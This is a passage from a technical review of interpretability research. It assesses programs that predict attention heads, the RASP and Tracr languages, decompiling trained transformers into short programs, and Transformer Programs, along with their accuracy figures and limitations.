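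A feature can be described formally without using the model's weights. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) introduces a structured language for the patterns of text that activate a feature, and reports that descriptions in this language are as accurate as those in ordinary sentences and more concise. These descriptions specify when a feature is active, but they do not explain how the head's attention activates it.

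### Python that predicts attention

Hayes and colleagues used language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python program for every attention head in four models. The sample sentences came from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The 1,664 programs cost about $150, or nine cents each. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.

Each program takes a text and returns a square matrix with one row per token. The row for a token contains the weights with which the head should attend to every token in the text. Many programs are simple. In one first-layer head of GPT-2, nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself, so a program can return ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another common pattern is to attend to the first token, for which a program could look like this:

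```python
def first_token_head(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1.0    # every token attends to the first one
    return A
```

To compare a program's matrix $P$ with the head's real matrix $A$, Hayes and colleagues use the same kind of overlap as Mu and Andreas, with attention weights in place of areas:

$$\text{overlap}(A, P) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, P_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, P_{ij})}.$$

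In a text of two tokens, the first can attend only to itself, because tokens in GPT-2 cannot attend to later ones. The second might give 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to itself, while the program above predicts 1 and 0.

| Attention | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first to first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| first to second | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| second to first | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
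| second to second | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.7** | **2.3** |

The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or 74 per cent. Because every row sums to one, the overlap also shows what share $e$ of the attention the program puts on the wrong tokens:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1-e}{1+e}.$$

In the example, 0.3 out of a total of 2 is misplaced, so $e$ is 15 per cent. The next table gives the mean overlap of the best program for each head and the corresponding share of misplaced attention.

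| Model | Heads | Mean overlap | Misplaced attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 12% |

These programs did much better than random or uniform attention. The fourth model, BERT, was the hardest to describe. Each of its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so there are more patterns to account for. Overlaps also varied widely around the means. A substantial fraction of heads had overlaps below 40 per cent, which means that at least 43 per cent of the attention was in the wrong place.

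In GPT-2, the programs generally fitted later layers better than earlier ones, whereas skip-gram rules fitted later layers worse. These results are compatible because the programs predict only where a head attends, while the skip-gram rules predict which features it outputs.

### Programs written for other heads

The means in the table come from choosing the best program for each head out of the whole library for that model. In GPT-2, the language model had written the best program for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases, or 138 of 144. In TinyLlama this was true of all heads but one. The programs meant for each head had a mean overlap of only 46 per cent in GPT-2 and 28 per cent in TinyLlama. An overlap of 28 per cent means that over half of the attention is misplaced. (The appendix that reports these figures also gives lower means for the best programs, 61 and 67 per cent.)

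Hayes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. This is plausible because many heads follow similar simple patterns. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and a narrow set of recurring programs fits most of Llama-3B's heads.

The scores show that a library of a few hundred short programs contains a decent match for many heads. They do not show that a language model can work out what a head does by looking at its attention, because the program it wrote for a head usually fitted that head worse than some other program in the library did. The logic of the program chosen for a head, such as a rule about verbs and their objects, was therefore usually a guess about a different head.

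Choosing the best of several hundred programs for each head also raises the scores, partly by luck if the same sentences are used for choosing and scoring. TinyLlama and Llama-3B had libraries of around 700 programs, while GPT-2 had 144, so there were more candidates for each head in the larger models. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have narrower roles and are therefore easier to describe. Library size could explain part of the difference between GPT-2 and the other two models, but not Llama-3B's lead over TinyLlama, because TinyLlama had slightly more programs.

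### Where a head looks and what it adds

Even a program with 100 per cent overlap would describe only part of a head. It replaces the queries and keys, but not the weights that determine what the head copies or any of the MLPs. In GPT-2, the query and key matrices make up about a sixth of a layer's weights, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4 per cent of the weights in the layers.

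A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The value vector at that token is often close to zero, in which case the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The rule "attend to the first token" then accurately describes where the head attends, but misleadingly suggests that the head is doing something with that token.

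Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how common inactive heads are in 14 language models. On average, they could set more than 12 per cent of the heads to zero, choosing different heads for each input, and keep accuracy on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark within 1 per cent of the original model's. Measuring the size of each head's output was usually the best way to identify inactive heads. Looking only for attention to the first token missed some of them, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still output almost nothing if those tokens all have small value vectors.

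### Replacing heads and deleting them

Hayes and colleagues also ran the programs inside the models, replacing the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads where overlap was highest. They call this an interchange intervention, although the new attention pattern comes from a program and not from a run on another input. In the most favourable case, replacing 25 per cent of a model's heads raised perplexity by only 16 per cent, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 14 per cent. The test texts came from TinyStories, as did the fitting data. Programs with higher overlap tended to raise perplexity less when inserted, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

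They then tested six multiple-choice benchmarks on science, everyday physics and common sense, which they treat as out of distribution relative to the fitting data. (A later section discusses what counts as a real distribution shift.) Replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of the heads did not significantly reduce performance, so they conclude that their method captures almost everything those heads do.

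That conclusion depends on how the models would have performed with worse programs, or with none. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with several alternatives. Using fixed positional patterns in just 5 per cent of TinyLlama's heads raised its perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent. With randomly chosen programs of the wrong category in a quarter of its heads, TinyLlama correctly answered 25.5 per cent of the questions in SciQ, a science benchmark with four options per question, about the same as guessing. Hayes and colleagues' own programs did far better. But a wrong attention pattern is worse than none, because the head then copies information from the wrong places and passes it on to the rest of the network.

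Deletion is a fairer alternative, because it removes the head's contribution without replacing it. If a model does as well on a benchmark without a head as with a program in its place, the result is no evidence that the program describes the head. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the slight improvements they saw at low levels of replacement may have come from something like pruning, the removal of parts that a network doesn't need.

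The benchmark scores are also fairly imprecise. Each is based on 200 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

Other researchers have found that removing many heads barely changes benchmark scores. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that attended most to the first token and did not train the models further. The table compares mean accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

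| Model | Share removed | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

Deleting the heads from Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled its perplexity and lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about four points. The deleted heads evidently helped the model predict text, but it could answer most of the questions without them. The two measures can also rank methods differently. Another way of choosing what to remove from the same model gave a lower perplexity (10.8) but also a lower accuracy (57.2 per cent).

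Many of the heads that Hayes and colleagues studied also attend mainly to the first token, so stable benchmark scores are weak evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and the programs did far better on it than the fixed positional patterns. The strong link between overlap and damage also suggests that accurate attention patterns affect the models' performance. But heads with simple patterns may be easy to describe and also contribute little, so deleting them might do little harm too. Comparing each program with the deletion of the same head would help to separate these explanations. The perplexity results also come from the same kind of simple stories that were used to fit the programs.

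When programs replaced more than 40 per cent of the heads, performance on several benchmarks fell but stayed clearly better than random guessing. Beating random guessing is a low standard, and the models still had their MLPs and remaining heads, so the result does not show how much the programs contributed.

These results also don't show that the programs gain anything by responding to the words in a sentence. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced attention matrices in BERT and two similar models with each head's average attention over many texts, which depended on position but not on the words. Replacing half of the matrices caused little or no loss on six language tasks, and replacing all of them reduced performance by 8 per cent on average. These numbers are not comparable with those of Hayes and colleagues, because the models had an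 extra classifier on top, trained after the replacement, which could partly make up for the change. But the same constant matrices would make a good baseline for the Python programs, because if a program does no better than its head's average pattern, its rules about words and grammar add nothing to the description.

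## Recovering programs from ordinary transformers

A Python program for one attention head doesn't describe the rest of the model, and it can use operations that no transformer has. A language limited to what a transformer can do helps in describing a whole transformer. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). They had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks and wanted a counterpart of the automaton for transformers.

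### The operations of RASP

In RASP, every variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. A program starts with `tokens`, which holds the input symbols, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds new sequences from these with operations modelled on the parts of a transformer.

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
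| select | compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition | attention pattern |
| aggregate | averages a sequence over the marked positions | output of an attention head |
| element-wise | combines the values at a single position | MLP |

The following program, in slightly simplified notation, finds the most frequent letter in a string of a's, b's and c's.

```
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
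frac_a = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
frac_b = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
frac_c = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == "c" else 0)
most   = letter with the largest fraction
```

The first line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The next three lines average over the marked positions, which gives each letter's share of the string so far. The last line is element-wise, since it only compares three numbers at the same position. On the string `abbcb`, the variables take these values:

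| | a | b | b | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_a` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| `frac_b` | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| `frac_c` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| `most` | a | tie | b | b | b |

The answer for the whole string is in the last column.

RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions, as in attention. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues wrote one for strings with two types of bracket that must balance separately. For each type, it subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones and checks that the difference is never negative and ends at zero. This takes two layers and three heads. The program implements the pair of counters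 from the start of this report, so it accepts `([)]`. Another of their programs recognises properly nested brackets of any number of types, which showed for the first time that transformers can in principle do so.

A transformer may not learn a particular program even if it could run it. When Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reproduce a RASP program's attention patterns as well as its outputs, it reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on a counting task. With ordinary training, transformers only occasionally arrived at the RASP solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the attention of a transformer trained to reverse strings only partly matched the RASP program.

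### From programs to weights and back

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works roughly like this:

1. Write the program as a graph of operations and list the values that each variable can take.
2. Turn each element-wise operation into an MLP and each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head, using hand-built blocks.
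3. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
4. Give every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and fill in the weight matrices.

For example, a program that computes the share of x's so far needs a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one marks the x's and one holds the result. On `xacx`, an MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the coordinate that marks the x's, and an attention head averages the values up to each position to get 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

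Compiled transformers are useful for testing interpretability methods because the algorithm each one runs is known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a method for judging whether two networks use the same algorithm. They hand-coded six different RASP solutions to one task as transformers and made 100 variants of each. The method correctly distinguished the six groups.

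The compiler can also supply training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a larger transformer to recover each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73 per cent of its answers computed the same function as the original, and 26 per cent were identical to it.

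This success is weak evidence that decompilation would work on trained networks. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, and each variable has its own coordinates. A decompiler can learn to recognise the compiler's building blocks, which is much easier than finding variables that share coordinates in a dense matrix. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge this difference. Their decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method.

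One of their own experiments shows that a little training can make a network stop working the way its program specifies. They took a compiled network that sorts numbers and trained a single matrix to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. The original had a separate coordinate for each position a number could take in the sorted list, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity.

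### Rewriting a trained transformer

Huang and colleagues start from ordinarily trained transformers with no known program. Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), differs from RASP mainly in its attention. In D-RASP, `select` returns scores instead of true or false, and `aggregate` passes them through a softmax, so some positions can count for more than others. This lets them rewrite a transformer exactly before simplifying it.

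The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the start it is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, and D-RASP keeps these as separate variables, `token` and `pos`. An attention head computes a weighted average of whatever it receives, so its output also splits into a part that came from tokens and a part that came from positions. With one layer and one head, the program looks roughly like this:

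```
w1 = select(token, token)
w2 = select(token, pos)
w3 = select(pos, token)
w4 = select(pos, pos)
seen_tokens    = aggregate(w1 + w2 + w3 + w4, token)
seen_positions = aggregate(w1 + w2 + w3 + w4, pos)
m = element_wise(token, pos, seen_tokens, seen_positions)
output = softmax(sum of project(v) over all five variables v)
```

Each select comes with a matrix of scores. For `w1` the matrix is

$$A = E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E,$$

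where the columns of $E$ are the token vectors. It has one row for each possible current token and one column for each possible earlier token, and its entries state how strongly the first attends to the second. This is the same calculation as Friedman and colleagues' attention scores, with tokens in place of autoencoder features. The size of the matrix depends on the alphabet and not on the width of the network, so a person can look up what the entry for "a" and "b" means. The project operation uses a similar matrix to turn a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

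In a deeper network, each variable stands for a path, such as "the token, moved by the second head of layer 1 and then by the first head of layer 3". With four heads per layer, every existing variable gains four moved copies, and treating each input to the MLP separately doubles the total, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The program starts with two variables and has 2,000 when the fourth layer begins. Each of the four heads in that layer then needs a select for every pair of variables, or 16 million selects. The program for one four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, almost all of which are these selects.

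The rewriting is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the first section left out of its formula for a layer. It subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of a vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which is different for every input. Because of this division, the output for a sum is no longer the sum of the outputs for its parts. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

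$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In real networks the replacement usually changes something, so they train the constants $\gamma'$ to keep the outputs as close as possible to the transformer's, then measure how often the predictions stay the same.

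### From sixteen million lines to three

An exact program of 16 million lines explains no more than the weights do. To shorten it, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the current input. Training adjusts all the gates together, with a penalty for open gates and another for changing the network's outputs. Huang and colleagues prune in stages, so they never write out the full program. They first remove whole connections between components, then unfold what is left into paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual pairs inside each select.

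Varying the penalty for open gates gives a curve of programs that trade off length against agreement with the network, much like PySR's curve of formulas. Decompilation succeeds if some program on the curve matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The shortest such program is the result. A program matches on an input only if it agrees with the network at every position where the network was trained to make a prediction. In the bracket task, the two must agree on the full set of legal next symbols after each bracket.

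In the final step, Huang and colleagues try to replace what remains with named primitives from a small library. A score matrix might become "the same token" or "the position just before", and an MLP might become "keep only the largest entry". They accept a primitive if the match stays high enough. If none works, they make a matrix easier to read by pushing its entries towards zeros and whole numbers, or display what an MLP does on sample inputs.

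For finding the most frequent letter, the 16,201,616-line program shrank to three lines, as did the 56-line program of a one-layer network. The first line averages the tokens seen so far to get each letter's share, the second turns each share into that letter's score, and the third applies the softmax. Apart from the softmax, this is the RASP program above, with one variable holding all the shares.

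The match shows that the surviving paths are enough to produce the network's outputs, but the network may also use other paths. If two heads both count letters, pruning can remove one without changing any prediction. The constants also help preserve the match, because they are trained to limit the damage from closing a gate. The criterion tests only whether the outputs match after these changes. It doesn't test causal match, although the program's variables would be natural candidates for interchange interventions.

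### Which networks had programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2 on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The networks had one, two or four layers; one, two or four heads; and residual streams of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. They were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested for length generalisation on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the researchers tried many combinations of settings and kept the network that generalised best, along with some others for comparison.

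| | Tasks or languages | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes included sorting, counting from one number to another and several kinds of copying. The three failures were binary addition, copying strings with many repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. This pattern fits Huang and colleagues' starting conjecture, which links short RASP programs to length generalisation. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a reason to expect this link: short RASP programs define functions that are easy for a transformer to represent.

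### A program that copies

One of the clearest results comes from a network with two layers of one head each that copies a list of numbers with no repeats. Its input might be `14 23 6 9` followed by a separator, after which it has to produce the same four numbers and an end marker. In simplified form, the program is:

```
back     = select(pos, pos, "the position just before")
previous = aggregate(back, token)
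match    = select(token, previous, "the same token")
next     = aggregate(match, token)
output   = softmax(project(next) + small preference for the end marker)
```

The first two lines label every position with the number before it, so the 6 carries the label 23. Suppose the network has produced `14 23` so far. The current token is 23, so the third line selects the position labelled 23, which holds the 6, and the fourth line retrieves the 6 as the next output. After the 9, no number is left to retrieve, so the preference for the end marker makes it the next output. A special rule for the separator makes the copy begin with the first number.

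This is the induction mechanism that Redwood Research examined in a language model, but the pipeline found it automatically. Every operation in the program has a named primitive, and the program matches the network on 94 per cent of inputs. The list can't contain repeats under this rule, because if 23 occurred twice, two positions would carry the label 23 and the program would average the numbers found there.

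When single symbols can repeat but pairs of neighbours cannot, the network has to match two symbols at a time. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in training. The earlier program uses a separate select for each symbol of the pair and adds the scores, so a position matching both gets the highest score. In the later program, an MLP combines three neighbouring symbols into one variable, then a single select compares these combinations. Accuracy was almost the same at both points, so the mechanism kept changing after performance had stopped improving.

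### A program for nested brackets

The program for round brackets nested up to four deep, which the first section introduced, has four lines. The first line averages over all symbols so far to give the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets. The second is an element-wise operation that determines which symbols are legal, and the other two convert its result into a prediction. Subtracting the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets, then dividing by the start marker's share, gives the depth, as the table shows.

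| Prefix | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Surplus ÷ start | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |
| `((` | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | `(` `)` |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | `)` |
| `(((()` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3 | `(` `)` |
| `(((())))` | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | `(` or end |

The program adds two conditions to the one for opening brackets given in the first section: a closing bracket is legal if the surplus is positive, and the end is legal if the surplus is zero. Yao and colleagues' hand-designed transformer also starts by averaging brackets, but the trained network has only one layer and doesn't need a separate code for each depth.

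However, the program does not contain these three conditions. Its second line is still a small neural network, because no primitive was good enough to replace it. People inferred the conditions from the network's outputs on sample inputs. The conditions are correct for strings of any length, but the network has to detect ever finer differences as strings get longer. The 150th bracket, for example, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of the total. The transformer's accuracy fell to 98.3 per cent on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The program matches the transformer on 99 per cent of inputs overall, so it may well reproduce some of these errors, which the three conditions would avoid.

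For depth limits of 2 and 12, the networks weighted opening and closing brackets unequally, so the programs needed extra steps. The depth-12 program has 14 lines.

### How much the programs leave open

Many other steps also need a person to interpret them. In the published programs, named primitives replaced 34 per cent of the selects, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The rest appear as heatmaps or samples. In the sorting program, for example, the select is a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. A reader can see that the highest entries in each row are for numbers just above the current one, and conclude that the network selects the next larger number. This interpretation is reasonable, but the match score applies only to the matrix.

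Making a program more readable can make it less faithful. One network took three interleaved strings of 0s and 1s and had to find the more common digit in each. After pruning, its program matched the network on 92 per cent of inputs, but the more readable version matched on only 80 per cent. For one of the counting networks, the match fell from 94 to 86 per cent. Both readable versions are below the 90 per cent threshold, although other networks for the same two tasks had readable programs that stayed above it.

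Huang and colleagues say they based the threshold on common sense. How strict it is depends on the task. If an input has 50 scored positions and errors are independent, a 90 per cent match on whole inputs means 99.8 per cent agreement at each position. Finding the most frequent letter has only one scored position, so the program could give a different answer on one input in ten. The average also may not show where the disagreements are. For most tasks, the test inputs were spread evenly over lengths up to 150. A program with a 90 per cent match could agree perfectly with the transformer up to length 100 and disagree with it on 30 per cent of the longer inputs.

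Training used strings of up to 50 symbols, but both the pruning that fitted the program and the measurement of the match used strings of up to 150. The match on the longer strings therefore shows that the program describes how the network generalises beyond its training lengths, but not that a program fitted only to short strings would have predicted this.

All the networks were small and trained on a single task. The method also assumes that the network has a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, since language models have induction heads like the one in the copying network, but nobody has yet used the method to extract such a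 program from a language model.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues argue that non-generalising networks probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They therefore do not count the failures on these networks against their method. Their experiments support this argument for some networks but not for others.

Six of the networks that could not be decompiled were right on at least 99.4 per cent of inputs up to length 50 but did badly on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues repeated the decompilation for these six using only inputs of up to 50 symbols, and it worked for three. These three have programs for the range on which they perform well, and the first attempt failed because it also had to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. The other three still could not be decompiled. Making layer normalisation linear was enough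 to bring the match with the original network close to zero, even on inputs that the network almost always got right, which is better evidence of a complicated mechanism.

Decompilation failed on five formal languages on which the network generalised. One was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for limits of two and four. The network was 100 per cent accurate on this language at every length tested. An automaton with five states also solves the task, so it is a short description that must agree with the network on practically all of the test strings. The method still could not find a short program that follows the network's internal steps. The immediate obstacle was that layer normalisation could not be made linear. A program that included the division in layer normalisation might still be short.

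Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program for this reason, or because an MLP does not split into separate parts for its inputs. They consider this uncommon, but the method failed on five of 14 languages, which is a substantial share. Their view has some support, because most of the networks that failed also kept many connections when pruned with the original layer normalisation in place. Theory also predicts the failure on one of the five languages, because a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express that language.

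Networks that differ only in their random starting weights also show exceptions to the link between generalising and decompiling. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved strings, none generalised, yet two could be decompiled. Those two may have fallen just short of the threshold for generalising, which was more than 90 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs. On counting, only one network generalised, and only that one could be decompiled. A success for a task therefore shows only that at least one network learned a short program.

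Failures to decompile a network partway through training are also hard to interpret. The method could not decompile the copying network after 1,400 training steps, though it could decompile the finished one. At step 1,400 the network was already right on 99.9 per cent of inputs up to length 50, 99.2 per cent of those up to 100 and 81 per cent of those up to 150. The induction mechanism was probably already doing much of the copying, alongside other mechanisms that later disappeared or stopped mattering. If so, the network already contained most of a short program that the method could not extract.

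## Transformers trained so that they can be rewritten as programs

Huang and colleagues had no guarantee that they could decompile ordinarily trained transformers. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Learning Transformer Programs* by training only restricted transformers that convert directly into Python. Each program matches its network exactly because it consists of the operations that the network performs.

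### A slot for every variable

Friedman and colleagues give each variable its own block of coordinates in the residual stream, much as the Tracr compiler does. A variable with eight possible values gets eight coordinates, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. Each component writes its result to a new block and leaves the old ones alone. The components also have to follow strict rules:

- An ordinary attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table assigns a single key value to each query value. The head attends to the nearest position with that key value, or to the start marker if there is none, and copies the value variable from there.
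- A second type of head counts, by adding up a number over all matching positions.
- An MLP reads two variables and outputs one. If each variable has $k$ possible values, there are only $k^2$ inputs, so the translation tries them all and prints a lookup table.

Only the final step keeps ordinary real-valued weights. In that step, each variable raises or lowers the score of every possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

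One of the learned programs labels each prefix of a string of round and curly brackets as balanced, incomplete or invalid. In simplified form, part of it reads:

```
previous = the bracket just before this one
code     = 13 if previous and this one form "(}" or "{)",
           otherwise some other number
alarm    = the code at the nearest position where code is 13
```

A first-layer head computes `previous`, an MLP computes `code`, and a second-layer head computes `alarm`, so that later positions also register the error. These steps catch the mismatch in `({)}` but miss the one in `({}}`, where the last bracket has the wrong type but follows another closing bracket. Other parts of the program must handle such cases. At the third bracket, the second-layer head selects code 4 instead of 13, for no reason evident in the program.

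Gradual training cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices directly. During training, each choice is therefore a weighted mixture of the options, with weights

$$p_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j + g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the learned score of option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise that makes the network try different options, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training, a process known as annealing. The table shows the effect on three options with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, leaving out the noise.

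| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After training, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice and discards the rest.

### Results in 2023

Friedman and colleagues tried the method on seven small tasks. Inputs were at most 16 tokens long for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that were correct. The last column gives the length of each program after automatic shortening.

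| Task | Accuracy | Lines | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the symbols that occur equally often | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Order symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

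Accuracy was above 99 per cent on five of the seven tasks, but the programs were long. For strings this short with one type of bracket, an automaton with fewer than 20 states makes no errors.

The method also worked on some real text. In named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for always giving each word its most common label. (F1 combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of real names found.) The program and the transformer were both small networks that started from the same pretrained word vectors and had no other pretraining. On four text classification datasets, the programs came within three points of the standard transformer. However, a simple classifier that ignores word order came within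 about one point of the programs on three of the four, so these datasets are a weak test of what attention can do.

When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the vocabulary and the maximum length in the artificial tasks from 8 to 16, both kinds of network did worse, but the programs' performance fell faster. In the hardest setting, the programs were more than 50 points behind.

The restricted networks can often represent a perfect solution that training fails to find. To reverse a string, for example, one head can find the end, an MLP can subtract the current position from the length, and a second head can copy the symbol at the resulting position. Two-layer networks trained from scratch on the larger version of this task got about 24 per cent of the tokens right. When the researchers set the heads' choices by hand and trained only the MLP, accuracy rose to between 94 and 95 per cent. When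 they set everything except which variables the second head reads, accuracy was between 14 and 20 per cent. One wrong choice of variable can make an otherwise correct program useless, and training then provides little information about which choice to change.

### An exact program and an understood one

A program is exact if it gives the same output as the network on every input. To understand the program, a person also has to know how its steps produce the answer, well enough to predict its output without running it. Transformer Programs are guaranteed to be exact, but people are often far from understanding them this well.

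Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines, not counting the final weights, that was over 99 per cent accurate. One head checks whether the list contains a 1 or a 4, rather than comparing numbers as a programmer would expect. If it finds a 1, it raises the score for the answer 1 at the first two positions, and if it finds a 4, it raises the score for the answer 4 at positions three to six. The program sorts by combining many such guesses, which are reasonable for short lists of small numbers. They suggest reading such a program as a collection of separate functions that each make sense alone, rather than as one algorithm.

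Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, show how little this can explain. They trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks and measured how often the complete answer was right, as well as how often each token was. Their best network for ordering by frequency got 82.89 per cent of tokens right but only 16.45 per cent of complete answers. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1, although one of its heads had correctly counted four 4s. The table shows how this count affected the second position of the answer.

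| Source of points | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| **Total** | **7.310** | **14.353** |

This explains the error arithmetically, since the points add up exactly and the count of 4s decided the answer, but it doesn't explain why four 4s should count so heavily against the answer 3. The program has 2,145 lines and 96 heads and MLPs, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its overall algorithm.

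An exact program is useful even to someone who doesn't fully understand it. Another of their programs counts how often each number occurs, and it made no mistakes on a test sample. An automatic solver then found that it outputs six when the input is seven 4s. Reading the code revealed that the program counted seven correctly but had no label for that answer, because seven was never the correct answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with high counts, retrained five networks, and ran each on all 335,922 possible inputs without finding an error. When a program matches its network exactly, a check like this or a formal proof of the program also applies to the network, whereas the proof of the addition program from MIPS, the method for recurrent networks, covered only the program.

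The guarantee applies only once the network's choices have become discrete, and the network can perform much worse then than it did before. Partway through training on addition, one of Lee and colleagues' networks still used mixtures and got 90.50 per cent of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16 per cent. After training had made its choices discrete, the network scored 56.12 per cent, still far below its earlier peak.

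### More flexible heads

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) made three changes intended to make such networks more accurate and easier to train.

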